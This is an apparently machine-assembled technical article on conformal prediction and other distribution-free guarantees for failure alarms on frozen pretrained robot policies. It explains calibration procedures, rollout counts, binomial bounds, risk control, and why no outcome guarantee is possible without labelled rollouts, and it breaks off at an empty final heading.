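# Distribution-free uncertainty guarantees for a robot policy when only the pretrained base policy is available

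## What is missing when only the base policy is available?

A robot policy is a rule that turns what a robot senses into its next action. In current robotics it is usually a neural network, and its user often receives only the trained weights, without the training recordings or a second network for comparison. Such a policy outputs an action for every input, including inputs on which it will fail. Distribution-free methods, the best known of which is conformal prediction, bound how often a prediction or an alarm is wrong, without assuming a particular probability distribution for the data. The guarantees they can offer depend on what the user can still compute and measure.

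### Policies learned from demonstrations

Most learned policies for robot arms are trained by imitation. A person guides the robot through a task, often by remote control, while software records camera images, joint positions and commands. Training then adjusts the network until it reproduces the commands in these recordings, which are called demonstrations. The amount of demonstration data varies widely. *Vision-Language-Action Models*, a survey of 89 works (Kadam and Parsa, 2026), lists 50 demonstrations per task for ACT, a two-armed system from 2023, and about 10,000 hours for π0, a general-purpose model for many kinds of robot.

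Kadam and Parsa define a policy as a conditional probability distribution from which the robot draws its next actions,

$$A \sim \pi(\,\cdot \mid o).$$

The observation $o$ contains camera images, a written instruction and the robot's joint and gripper state. The output $A$ is an action chunk, a short sequence of future actions that the policy produces at once. The robot carries out some or all of the chunk and then queries the policy again. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a large policy of this form built from a network already trained on web images and text.

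The output is a distribution because demonstrators differ. If half of them pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the average path runs straight into it. Many policies therefore sample an action instead of averaging. Gaussian mixture models sample from a mix of several typical actions, while diffusion and flow-matching models start from random noise and refine it step by step into a chunk. Because of this sampling, the same image can produce two different chunks.

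### Weights without data

Physical Intelligence (2025), the company behind π0, released the model's code and weights, several fine-tuned versions and the code for further fine-tuning. Its list of released items does not include the training data, which came partly from Open X-Embodiment, a public pool of robot recordings, and partly from seven of the company's own robot platforms. An outside user can download the public part, but a scene missing from it may still be in the company's own recordings.

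This is the normal situation for industrial models, most of which, according to Kadam and Parsa, are trained mainly on their makers' own data. Documentation can also be limited. Only the first of the four releases in NVIDIA's GR00T line has a paper. Some releases include more. *A1* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the training code, data pipeline and intermediate checkpoints of its VLA along with the weights. But a user who wants a particular industrial policy has to use it as a frozen base policy.

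"Having the policy" can mean several things. A company may run the policy on a remote server and return only its actions, or it may provide the whole network.

| What the user can reach | What the user can compute | What is still absent |
|---|---|---|
| Action samples | The spread of repeated samples for one observation | The probability of each action, and the cause of the spread |
| Likelihoods | How strongly the policy favours an action | Evidence that the favoured action is right |
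| Internal activations | How similarly the network encodes two observations | A record of the encodings that occurred in training |
| Weights | How the output changes when the network changes slightly | The demonstrations, and independently trained sibling policies |

The levels in the table are not strictly nested. A VLA that emits actions as discrete tokens assigns each token a probability, so obtaining likelihoods takes almost no extra computation. Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* that computing a likelihood for a flow-matching policy requires solving an additional differential equation, which takes a prohibitive amount of computation in high dimensions. Someone with all the weights of a flow-matching policy such as π0 may therefore still lack usable likelihoods.

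Methods that use deeper access to the policy also tend to need other data. The failure detector in *SAFE* (2025) uses a VLA's internal activations, but it is trained on rollouts (complete attempts at a task) that people have labelled as successes or failures. Whatever their level of access, users have to run the robot to get those labels.

### Missing knowledge and inherent randomness

A policy's output can be uncertain for two reasons. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in the policy's training, and more demonstrations of the right kind reduce it. Inherent (aleatoric) uncertainty remains however many demonstrations there are, because people solve a task in several valid ways or because contact between objects is partly random.

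Römer and colleagues separate the two with entropy $H$, a measure of how widely a distribution spreads. With $\mathcal{D}$ for the demonstrations and $\theta$ for a set of network weights,

$$\text{epistemic uncertainty} = H\big[p(A \mid o, \mathcal{D})\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\, H\big[p(A \mid o, \theta)\big].$$

The first term is the spread of the combined prediction of all networks that are plausible given the demonstrations. The second is the average spread of their individual predictions. If every plausible network goes left half the time and right half the time, the two terms are equal, so the epistemic part is zero. If half the networks always go left and the other half always go right, all the uncertainty is epistemic.

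A user with a single frozen policy has only one $\theta$, so the estimates of both terms are identical and their difference is zero for every observation. Drawing more action samples does not help, because it only estimates that one policy's spread more precisely.

The spread of a single policy's actions can nevertheless happen to track missing knowledge. Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026), in *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, measured the entropy of action chunks from SmolVLA, a small open VLA, on ten simulated household tasks. When seven of the tasks had no demonstrations, tasks with fewer demonstrations tended to have higher entropy (a rank correlation of 0.64). Once every task had some demonstrations, the correlation fell to 0.21.

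### A case that needs the missing material

Residual reinforcement learning is a way to improve a policy that someone else has trained by training only a small second network. The base policy stays frozen and proposes an action $a_b$. The second network, called the residual policy, learns by trial and error to output a correction $a_r$, and the robot executes the sum $a_b + a_r$. Before it has learned useful corrections, the residual policy also alters actions that were already good. In one image-based task, the success rate of residual learning without any safeguard dropped to 0% at first and recovered only later.

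That result comes from Dodeja, Schmeckpeper and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating Residual Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation*, whose remedy is to leave the base policy alone where it is confident:

$$a_{\text{taken}} = \begin{cases} a_b & \text{if uncertainty} < \tau \\ a_b + a_r & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The threshold shrinks during training from a starting value $U$ towards zero, following $\tau = U e^{-\text{step}/\text{decay rate}}$, so the residual policy gradually gains control everywhere.

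They tried two measures of uncertainty. Distance to data is the straight-line distance from the current state $s$, a list of $F$ numbers, to the nearest state $d$ in the demonstrations:

$$u_{\text{dist}}(s) = \min_{d \in \mathcal{D}} \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{F} (d_i - s_i)^2}.$$

Ensemble variance is the disagreement among $N$ base policies. If policy number $k$ proposes the action $a^{(k)}$ in state $s$, and $\bar{a}$ is the average of all $N$ proposals, then

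$$u_{\text{ens}}(s) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{k=1}^{N} \big( a^{(k)} - \bar{a} \big)^2 .$$

The distance requires the demonstrations and the variance requires several policies. A user with only the base policy can compute neither.

Dodeja and colleagues tested their approach on three simulated tasks from the Robosuite benchmark (lifting a block, moving a can to another table, and fitting a square nut over a bolt) and in a simulated kitchen where the robot must complete four sub-goals. They used five random seeds and 20 runs for each evaluation. With Gaussian-mixture base policies, the distance measure outperformed every competing method on all three Robosuite tasks. With diffusion base policies, their approach performed best on the can task and on the kitchen task with clean demonstrations, and it roughly matched the best competitor on the nut task. The policy also transferred to a real arm without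 further training, though they ran only ten trials per policy.

The kitchen benchmark has two more sets of demonstrations, Kitchen Partial and Kitchen Mixed. Both contain undirected play, in which people moved things around without pursuing the full task, and only one includes any recordings that happen to solve it. On both sets, the method that uses distance to data failed to improve on the base policy. The method assumes that a confident base policy is also correct, and play data break that assumption. A state can be very close to a recorded one in which the person was doing something irrelevant to the task. The method then applies no correction, and the robot repeats the irrelevant movement.

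Ensemble variance did better on these two sets and produced an improvement, but distance to data did better on the kitchen task with clean demonstrations.

In an earlier workshop version of the study, Dodeja and colleagues included a measure that needs only the base policy. They drew five actions from the diffusion policy for the same state and measured the variance among them. This did worse than distance to data on the can task, which they attributed to the variance mixing epistemic and inherent uncertainty. Results on the two play-data kitchens remained poor.

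### The same two measures on large policies

Researchers have since applied both ideas to VLAs, with the same requirements. Keller and colleagues replace raw distance with a variance that grows as an observation's internal encoding moves away from those of the training demonstrations. Their method keeps the policy frozen and doesn't need a second policy. Across the ten tasks, the variance had a rank correlation of 0.77 with failure, compared with 0.75 for the disagreement between two policies. But the method still needs the training demonstrations, and ranking the tasks by how few demonstrations they had did slightly better than either score, at 0.82. On this benchmark, both scores largely measured which tasks the training had covered.

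The study also found that an unfamiliar input can be harmless, the reverse of the kitchen problem, where a familiar input can lead to failure. Mild noise on the camera images raised the score computed from the wrist camera but caused no observed loss of success.

Römer and colleagues consider it too expensive to pretrain several large policies from scratch for an ensemble, so they fine-tune one base policy several times on the same broad dataset, in a different random order each time. A user without the original demonstrations could try this with public recordings. However, it is an open question how well disagreement among the fine-tuned copies reflects the original base policy's uncertainty.

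Dodeja and colleagues called for a more robust measure of epistemic uncertainty, and expected that with a reliable one their approach could extend to robot foundation models, the large general-purpose policies that include VLAs. Two systems have applied residual corrections to such models without that measure. In *Find Something You Can't Do*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) added a residual policy to a frozen π0.5, a successor of π0, and raised success on eight real-world tasks from 55% to 71.9%. Their system uses a learned estimate of future reward, rather than the base policy's uncertainty, to determine when to apply the correction. *VLaRL* (2026) feeds the residual policy the frozen VLA's internal encoding of the image and instruction.

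### From a tuned threshold to a guarantee

Even with a perfect uncertainty measure, the threshold in the residual method would provide no guarantee, because no step in the procedure connects a value of $\tau$ to a probability of failure. Dodeja and colleagues set $U$ by hand for each task and base policy. When uncertainty is measured by distance to data, $U$ ranges from 0.000001 for lifting a block to 0.0025 in the kitchen, and on the can task it more than doubles when a diffusion policy replaces the Gaussian mixture. Since $\tau$ decays towards zero, the finished controller adds its correction almost everywhere, whatever the uncertainty. This is reasonable for a method meant to speed up learning, but it gives the user no warning signal at deployment.

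The simplest guarantee is an upper bound on the base policy's failure rate, the share of future rollouts that will fail under stated conditions. Fang and colleagues measured 55% success before adaptation, so the policy failed in 45% of their trials. A guarantee would add how much higher the true failure rate could plausibly be. Computing the bound requires only rollouts with known outcomes, not an uncertainty score, but the bound does not identify which attempts will fail.

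The user needs an alarm for that, and the guarantee then concerns the alarm's reliability. The false-alarm rate is the share of successful rollouts that trigger the alarm, and the missed-failure rate is the share of failed rollouts in which it does not sound in time. *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack* (2026) reports results for a detector on a frozen π0.5, tested on 2,772 rollouts, of which 135 failed. At the chosen threshold, the detector flagged 80% of the failures with a false-alarm rate of 2.0%. Because failures were rare, this meant about 53 false alarms alongside 108 correct ones. A lower threshold caught 96% of the failures but raised the false-alarm rate to 6.1%, and more than half of all alarms were then false. These are measured frequencies and do not bound the error rates on the next set of rollouts.

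The hardest property to guarantee is the safety of the whole system, which includes the base policy, the alarm and the fallback controller that takes over when the alarm sounds. A correct alarm can come too late to prevent a collision, and the fallback controller may do no better than the policy it replaces. Keller and colleagues tested a similar handover, made before execution, to a second policy trained on disturbed inputs. When the wrist camera went dark, the second policy succeeded in half of its attempts and the original in none. When something partly hid the target object from the main camera, the second policy's success rate was nine percentage points lower than the original's, so an alarm that switched policies in every such case would have made the system succeed less often.

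## How does conformal prediction produce a guarantee?

Error rates on past rollouts bound future error rates only under an assumption that links the two. A classical approach is to assume that the data follow a particular type of probability distribution. For example, an engineer might assume that the uncertainty scores of successful rollouts are normally distributed, estimate their mean and standard deviation, and set the alarm threshold 1.64 standard deviations above the mean, so that 5% of successes exceed it. If more of the real scores exceed the threshold than would under a normal distribution, the false-alarm rate will be higher than 5%.

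Distribution-free guarantees hold whatever the shape of the score distribution, and they hold for 19 or 50 rollouts, not only in the limit of very many. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, describe conformal prediction as requiring no assumptions about the model and only minimal ones about the data. The data assumption is exchangeability, which roughly means that the order of the rollouts carries no information.

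### From scores to a threshold

The usual version, split conformal prediction, divides a dataset in two. It fits a model on one part, then measures the model's errors on the other, which the model has not seen. This second step is called calibration, and it is the only one the user of a pretrained robot policy needs to do, because the policy's maker has already done the fitting. For a failure alarm, calibration works as follows.

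1. Choose a score that the robot can compute while it works, with higher values meant to indicate trouble. Fix it before looking at any calibration rollouts.
2. Run the frozen policy under the conditions of intended use and record whether each rollout succeeds. Keep $n$ successful rollouts and their scores $S_1, \dots, S_n$.
3. Sort the scores. The threshold $\hat q$ is the $k$-th smallest, where $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$.
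4. During use, raise the alarm when the score exceeds $\hat q$.

Here $\alpha$ is the false-alarm rate the user will tolerate, and the brackets mean rounding up. With 50 successful rollouts and $\alpha = 5\%$, the product is $51 \times 0.95 = 48.45$, so the threshold is the 49th smallest score, or the second highest.

The textbook form of the method outputs a prediction set instead of an alarm. Given an input $x$, the score $s(x, y)$ measures how badly a candidate outcome $y$ fits, and the set contains every candidate that fits well enough:

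$$C(x) = \{\, y : s(x,y) \le \hat q \,\}.$$

*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2022) uses an image classifier as its example. The score is one minus the probability that the network assigns to the correct class, so a clear photograph yields a prediction set with one label and an ambiguous one yields several. Coverage is the probability that the set contains the true outcome. For the alarm, coverage is the probability that a successful rollout's score stays at or below the threshold, so 95% coverage means a 5% false-alarm rate.

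### The rank argument

Suppose first that no two scores are equal. Put the $n$ calibration scores and the score of one new successful rollout into a single sorted list. If the rollouts are exchangeable, the new score is equally likely to occupy each of the $n+1$ positions. The chance that it is among the $k$ lowest is therefore

$$P\big(S_{n+1} \le S_{(k)}\big) = \frac{k}{n+1},$$

where $S_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th smallest calibration score. Inserting the rank from step 3 gives

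$$P\big(S_{n+1} \le \hat q\,\big) = \frac{\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil}{n+1} \;\ge\; 1-\alpha .$$

This completes the proof. Ties between scores can only increase the coverage. Without ties, rounding up raises the coverage above the level the user asked for by less than $1/(n+1)$.

The $n+1$ in the formula matters when $n$ is small. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) set a failure detector's threshold at the 95th percentile of the scores from 10 successful real-world rollouts. That threshold can be no higher than the largest of the ten scores, which a new success exceeds with probability 1/11. The false-alarm rate supported by the rank argument is therefore about 9% at best, not the 5% one would expect from a 95th percentile.

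The proof of the guarantee doesn't use the policy's weights or its demonstrations. The version in Marques (2023), *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction*, reorders only the calibration and future examples, keeping the training examples fixed. The guarantee therefore holds even if the demonstrations came from another robot in another building, although the policy may well perform worse. The calibration rollouts, however, must come from the frozen policy, on the robot and in the conditions that the guarantee is meant to cover, and someone must record how each one ended.

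Like the model, the score can be arbitrary. Angelopoulos and Bates note that the guarantee holds even if the score is random noise. With $\alpha = 5\%$, an alarm built on such a score would go off in about 5% of successful rollouts and in only about 5% of failed ones. Conformal prediction controls the false-alarm rate, but how well the alarm detects failures depends on the score.

The guarantee covers only false alarms, because the calibration used only successes. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) proves a bound of this kind for a robot failure detector and notes that a matching bound for failures would require failure data. The rank argument also works for failed rollouts. A user who has $m$ of them and tolerates a missed-failure rate $\beta$ sets the threshold just below the failure score with rank $\lfloor \beta(m+1) \rfloor$. A new failure then stays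 under the threshold with probability at most $\beta$. Failures are hard to collect, however, because a good policy produces few of them.

In the same study, part of the detector is a small network trained on successful rollouts, and the experiments reused those rollouts for calibration. Reuse worked well in the tests, but according to the study, the proof requires separate rollouts for training and calibration. A network tends to give lower novelty scores to the rollouts it was trained on than to new ones. Reuse therefore tends to make the calibration scores, and so the threshold, too low, and false alarms can exceed $\alpha$.

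### Exchangeability

Random quantities $Z_1, \dots, Z_n$ are exchangeable if every reordering has the same joint distribution:

$$(Z_1, \dots, Z_n) \overset{d}{=} (Z_{\sigma(1)}, \dots, Z_{\sigma(n)}) \quad \text{for every permutation } \sigma .$$

Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. So are draws without replacement from a fixed list, for example when a user lists 60 starting positions for an object, picks 40 at random for calibration and keeps the other 20 for use. Exchangeable quantities can also depend on each other through a shared cause. For example, if a camera is slightly crooked during calibration and stays that way afterwards, all the rollouts share the same error, and reordering them doesn't change their joint distribution.

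The guarantee can fail when the shared cause changes between calibration and use. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, warns that robot trials may be correlated through shared setups, operators or continuous operation. If one operator resets the scene throughout calibration and a less careful one takes over afterwards, the later rollouts will differ systematically from the calibration rollouts. Testing easy object positions first and hard ones later has the same effect. The survey also notes that changing the control rate or the length of the observation history alters the system under test, so a threshold calibrated before such a change has no guarantee after it, even if the policy's weights stay the same.

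### One score for the whole rollout

Steps within a rollout are not exchangeable. Each camera image depends on the previous action, and a robot arm always approaches a cup before holding it. So 19 rollouts of 200 steps each, with one score per step, can't be counted as 3,800 calibration points.

Calibrating single steps would also control the wrong quantity, the false-alarm rate per step instead of per rollout. If every step of a successful rollout had a 5% chance of a false alarm and the steps were independent, a 100-step rollout would contain at least one false alarm with probability $1 - 0.95^{100}$, or 99.4%. Neighbouring steps in a real rollout are similar, which lowers this probability, but a per-step guarantee doesn't determine by how much.

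The remedy is to give each rollout a single score, most simply the maximum over its steps:

$$S_i = \max_t \, s_{i,t} .$$

Now only the rollouts have to be exchangeable, and the steps within each one can depend on each other in any way. If the maximum score in a rollout doesn't exceed the threshold $\hat q$, no step's score does. The robot therefore doesn't have to wait for the rollout to end. It compares each step's score with $\hat q$ and raises the alarm at the first step whose score exceeds it. The chance of an alarm at any point in a successful rollout is at most $\alpha$.

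Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, use conformal prediction to calibrate a monitor for two-armed robots. A separate network predicts what the cameras will show next and outputs its own uncertainty. They smooth this uncertainty over a window of 50 samples to remove brief spikes, then keep the maximum for each rollout. They say the guarantee therefore requires exchangeable rollouts but not exchangeable steps, and that hardware wear, sensor drift or a change in operator behaviour can invalidate it.

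The same device works for prediction sets. In *Control Barrier–Value Functions under Partial Observability* (2026), the robot has only an estimate $\hat x$ of its true state $x$, and the score is the largest estimation error in a rollout. Calibration yields a radius $q_\alpha$ such that

$$P\big( \lVert x(t_k) - \hat x(t_k) \rVert \le q_\alpha \ \text{ for all sampling times } t_k \big) \ge 1-\alpha .$$

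A controller can then keep that distance from obstacles throughout the rollout. But to calibrate the radius, the user must know the true state in the calibration rollouts, for instance from a motion-capture system.

Taking the maximum makes the threshold conservative. If the score always jumps when the gripper makes contact, even in good rollouts, that jump sets the threshold for the quiet phases too, and a smaller but abnormal rise during the approach goes undetected. Thresholds that vary over time can reduce this problem. Long tasks make it worse because a longer rollout has more chances to produce a high score. *eCP* (Bousias, Lindemann and Pappas, 2026) describes the equivalent problem for prediction sets, which can grow too large on long missions to be useful to a planner.

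### How many rollouts it takes

The threshold is one of the $n$ calibration scores only if its rank is at most $n$. This requires

$$\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil \le n, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad n \ge \frac{1}{\alpha} - 1 .$$

A 10% false-alarm rate therefore requires at least 9 successful rollouts, a 5% rate requires 19, and a 1% rate requires 99. With fewer rollouts, the formula sets the threshold to infinity, so the guarantee holds only because the alarm never sounds.

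Published robot experiments are often close to this limit. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* used 50 calibration rollouts for each simulated task but only 10 for each real one, and averaged its results over ten coverage levels from 90% to 99%. Ten rollouts are enough to guarantee 90% coverage but none of the nine higher levels, so the real-world results at those levels are measurements with no guarantee.

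Only successes count here, so the number of attempts is higher. A policy that succeeds 55% of the time, like the unadapted π0.5 in the trials by Fang and colleagues, needs about 35 attempts to produce 19 successes. Failures of a good policy take much longer to collect. A 5% missed-failure rate requires at least 19 failures, which would take about 390 attempts at the failure rate of just under 5% in the backtracking study.

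Even with the minimum number of calibration rollouts, the false-alarm rate depends considerably on which rollouts the user happens to collect. The rank argument averages over all the calibration sets the user might have collected, but the user collects one and keeps the resulting threshold. With $n = 19$ and $\alpha = 5\%$, the threshold is the largest of the 19 scores. Its true coverage is below $c$ exactly when all 19 scores fall in the lowest fraction $c$ of the score distribution, which has probability $c^{19}$ for independent rollouts. For $c = 0.90$ this is 13.5%, so about one in seven users who follow the procedure correctly will get an alarm with a false-alarm rate above 10%, which is twice the target.

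In general, if the scores have no ties, the coverage that belongs to one calibration set follows a Beta distribution, a family of distributions on the interval from 0 to 1:

$$\text{coverage} \sim \text{Beta}(k,\; n+1-k), \qquad k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil .$$

Marques derives this from exchangeability alone, as the share of covered cases in an endless series of future ones. The policy, the task and the score do not enter, so a user can work out the risk before running the robot at all. For a target of 5%:

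| Successful calibration rollouts | Score used as threshold | Average false-alarm rate | Chance that the true rate exceeds 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | none (infinite) | 0% | 0% (the alarm never sounds) |
| 19 | the highest | 5.0% | 13.5% |
| 50 | 2nd highest | 3.9% | 3.4% |
| 99 | 5th highest | 5.0% | 2.5% |
| 199 | 10th highest | 5.0% | 0.4% |

Precise coverage requires many calibration examples. According to Marques, it takes 1,270 to bring the coverage within one percentage point of 95% with 90% probability. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend about 1,000 for most purposes. A thousand is a modest number of labelled images, but 1,000 rollouts at two minutes each occupy a robot for 33 hours.

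A user can guard against an unlucky calibration set by calibrating on more successful rollouts. If the threshold is the largest of $n$ scores, the chance that the true false-alarm rate exceeds 5% is $0.95^n$, which drops below 5% at $n = 59$. So 59 successful rollouts give a false-alarm rate of at most 5% with 95% confidence, while 19 are enough for a rate of 5% on average. The threshold is usually higher with 59 rollouts, so it catches fewer failures.

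Statisticians call the standard conformal guarantee marginal because it averages over both situations and calibration sets. An alarm can therefore meet a 5% false-alarm target even if it goes off in every successful rollout in one dim corner of a warehouse, where 5% of the work takes place, and in none elsewhere. Coverage in each situation separately is a much stronger requirement.

### Counting failures directly

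The simplest rival to conformal prediction is the upper bound on the policy's overall failure rate. The user runs the policy $N$ times, counts $f$ failures, and asks how high the true failure rate $p$ could be without making so few failures implausible. The Clopper–Pearson upper bound is the value of $p$ that solves

$$\sum_{j=0}^{f} \binom{N}{j} p^{\,j} (1-p)^{N-j} = \delta ,$$

where $\delta$ is the accepted chance that the bound is wrong. The left side is the probability of seeing $f$ failures or fewer. With no failures it reduces to $(1-p)^N = \delta$, so that

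$$p_{\max} = 1 - \delta^{1/N} .$$

For 50 rollouts without a failure and $\delta = 5\%$, the upper bound is 5.8%. One failure among the 50 raises it to 9.1%. A bound of 1% requires 299 rollouts without a failure.

*CORE-RL* (2026) uses this bound to certify black-box policies. A policy passes if the upper bound on its failure rate is no higher than $p^*$, the highest failure rate the user can tolerate in the application. The user chooses $p^*$ separately from $\delta$, the accepted risk that an unlucky sample makes the bound too low.

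Small robot trials leave considerable uncertainty about a policy's true success rate. *Physical AI* calculates that 20 successes in 20 trials give a lower bound of 83.2%, using a two-sided 95% interval. Telling a 60% policy from a 70% one takes about 356 independent trials of each, at the usual 5% significance level and with an 80% chance of detecting the difference. *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (2024) revives a little-used, somewhat tighter bound that meets the chosen confidence level exactly. The Clopper–Pearson bound is slightly looser than necessary, so it needs more rollouts. In the survey's example of a tightened bound, a diffusion policy succeeded in 38 of 50 trials, an observed rate of 76%, but the 95% lower limit was still 64.1%.

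Binomial bounds also apply to an alarm's error rates if its threshold was fixed before the test and the rollouts are independent. If both conditions held for the detector in the backtracking study, its measured missed-failure rate of 20% would have a 95% upper bound of about 27%, and its measured false-alarm rate of 2.0% would have an upper bound of about 2.5%. The bound on missed failures is much looser because failures were rare.

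Conformal prediction selects a threshold and guarantees its error rate on average, while a binomial bound gives an upper limit on the error rate of a finished policy or alarm, with a stated confidence. If a user only has to decide whether the base policy is good enough to run, the binomial bound is sufficient and easier to explain.

### Bounding an expected loss

Coverage treats all errors alike, although spilling some water does less harm than breaking the glass. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method that instead bounds the average of a loss that reflects how serious each error is. The user chooses a setting $\lambda$, and larger values make the system more cautious. $L_i(\lambda)$ is the loss that would have occurred in calibration rollout $i$ at that setting, and it cannot exceed a known maximum $B$.

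Take a robot that stops when its score passes a limit, with a loss of 1 for a broken glass, 0.2 for a spill and 0 if it stops before either. One uninterrupted recording supplies the loss at every setting, because the user can check afterwards which limits would have stopped the robot in time. (This assumes that stopping is itself harmless.) The method then selects the least cautious setting that satisfies

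$$\frac{1}{n+1} \left( \sum_{i=1}^{n} L_i(\lambda) + B \right) \le \alpha ,$$

and the expected loss in the next rollout is at most $\alpha$.

The extra $B$ is the worst possible loss for the rollout that has not happened yet. If the new rollout's losses were already known, we could find $\lambda'$, the least cautious setting at which the average of all $n+1$ losses is at most $\alpha$. By exchangeability, the new rollout is equally likely to be any of the $n+1$, so its expected loss at $\lambda'$ is at most $\alpha$. The setting actually selected is at least as cautious as $\lambda'$ because it was chosen assuming the worst possible loss for the new rollout. Its expected loss is therefore also at most $\alpha$, provided the loss is monotone, meaning that more caution never increases the loss in any rollout. If the loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, the procedure reduces to split conformal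 prediction, with the same minimum of 19 rollouts at 5%.

Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on outlining growths in gut images. The loss was the share of growth pixels missed, and the target was 10%. Over 1,000 random splits, each with 1,000 calibration images, the loss averaged 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. Although the average was below the target, many individual splits exceeded it.

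*CORA* (2026) applies risk control to a software agent that operates phone apps, and the same construction works directly for robot actions. The agent executes an action only if its risk score is low enough. The loss is 1 if the agent executes a harmful action and 0 otherwise. Blocking more actions never increases this loss, so the loss is monotone. The bound applies to harmful executed actions as a share of all proposed actions, including blocked ones. *CORA* interprets a 1% setting to mean that at most 1% of autonomous actions are harmful, which is a stronger claim. If the agent blocks half of its proposals, up to 2% of the actions it executes could be harmful.

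Without monotonicity, the guarantee can fail completely. Angelopoulos and colleagues construct a loss whose expected value comes arbitrarily close to the maximum $B$, whatever the target. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) points out that non-monotonic losses arise naturally when $\lambda$ changes the policy's own behaviour. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) replaces monotonicity with a stability condition. A simpler fix is to replace the loss at each setting with the highest value it takes at that setting or any more cautious one. This restores the guarantee but is too cautious when the original loss fluctuates a lot.

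*What Must a Model Tell a Planner?* (2026) uses this repair for a planner that chooses routes for damaged robots. More caution can make the planner switch to a route that turns out to be impassable, so the original loss is not monotone. Each calibration example is a whole robot, and its loss is the share of missions on which the planner picks a route that the robot cannot complete. Falling back to a safe default counts as zero loss, so the bound does not limit how often this happens. At a target of 5%, the worst calibration splits for two versions of the planner had losses of 5.7% and 5.8%, which is consistent with the guarantee because it bounds only the average loss.

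## Is any guarantee possible with no outcome data?

Rollouts with known outcomes are slow to collect, but no distribution-free guarantee about success or failure is possible from only a pretrained policy's weights, actions and internal activations, plus camera images from the place where the robot will work. This holds for any score or algorithm and any number of images.

### Two worlds that look the same

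Suppose a robot has to lift a glazed cup. In one case the glaze is dry and the grip always holds. In the other, a film of oil too thin for the cameras to detect makes the cup slip every time. Until the gripper touches the cup, the images, joint readings and policy's actions have the same distribution in both cases.

Before each lift, a procedure has to answer "success", "failure" or "success or failure". The argument against a useful guarantee has four premises.

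1. The procedure has access to the policy and its observations, but to no outcomes.
2. The observations have the same distribution in both worlds.
3. The guarantee must hold in every possible world, because it is distribution-free.
4. The guarantee is about the outcome: the answer includes the true one with probability at least $1-\alpha$.

Since its inputs are alike, the procedure gives each answer equally often in both worlds. In the dry world it may leave out "success" with probability at most $\alpha$. In the oily world it may leave out "failure" with probability at most $\alpha$. Both limits apply to the same distribution of answers, so

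$$P(\text{the answer is "success or failure"}) \ge 1 - 2\alpha .$$

With $\alpha = 5\%$, at least 90% of the answers are "success or failure", which is useless. A procedure can reach this limit without any observations by answering "success" in a random 5% of cases, "failure" in another 5%, and "success or failure" in the rest.

The same limit applies to failure alarms. An alarm that sounds in at most a share $\alpha$ of dry lifts also sounds in at most a share $\alpha$ of oily ones, so it misses at least $1-\alpha$ of the failures. For example, an alarm with a 5% false-alarm rate misses at least 95% of failures in the oily world. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* likewise concludes that guarantees for its own failure detector would require successful and failed rollouts.

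If the two worlds don't look exactly alike, but the rate of positive results from every possible test for oil differs by at most $\eta$ between them, the bound only drops to $1-2\alpha-\eta$.

*Predictive Inference with Weak Supervision* (Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version in which each record narrows the outcome to a set of possibilities. On average, a valid procedure must include every outcome in that set with probability at least $1-\alpha$. The paper also proposes a weaker goal, that the answer contain at least one outcome compatible with the record. This helps when records are partial, but with no record, any non-empty answer meets this goal.

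Access to the demonstrations would not solve the problem either. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance (2022)* shows that a classifier's accuracy in a new setting cannot be estimated without an assumption about how that setting differs from the original, even given the complete distribution of labelled data in the original setting and of unlabelled inputs in the new one.

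A camera filming the whole attempt would show the cup falling, but that recording would be outcome data, whether a person or a program reads it. Some failures also cannot be seen on camera, such as a screw that looks tight but is loose.

### What each way out gives up

| Way out | Premise given up | What the guarantee then depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Record how some rollouts end | The procedure has no outcomes | Exchangeability of those rollouts with later ones |
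| Measure the hidden property, for example with a touch sensor | The worlds look alike | A known link between the measurement and success |
| Rule out one of the worlds, for example by assuming a minimum success rate | The guarantee holds in every world | An assumption that the observations can't check |
| Guarantee something else, such as how often an alarm sounds | The guarantee is about the outcome | Exchangeability of unlabelled rollouts |

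The last option takes the least effort. The rank argument behind split conformal prediction works on any exchangeable scores, so 19 rollouts with unknown outcomes are enough to set a threshold that, on average, at most $\alpha = 5\%$ of future rollouts will exceed. This limits how often the alarm interrupts work. If the user also knows that the policy's success rate is at least $p$, the false-alarm rate is at most $\alpha/p$. For a policy with 55% success, that is 9.1%, but there is still no bound on how many failures the alarm misses.

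More unlabelled data does not help determine the outcome. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift (2026)* points out that extra inputs only make the estimate of the input distribution more precise, and that distribution is the same in both worlds. Simulated or borrowed outcomes can help, but only under an assumption that links the conditions they came from to the conditions in which the policy will be used.

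The same difficulty arises in medicine, where a patient either receives a treatment or does not, and nobody observes the other outcome. Tao, Zhou and Yang (2026), in *Impossibility of Distribution-Free Predictive Inference for Individual Treatment Effects*, fill in the missing outcomes to make the treatment's effect equal any number they choose, without changing the observed data. A valid prediction set must therefore include any given number with high probability, so its expected length is infinite. They obtain useful intervals under extra assumptions, most importantly that a patient's two potential outcomes are independent given the patient's recorded characteristics.

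### Calibrating on the model's own predictions

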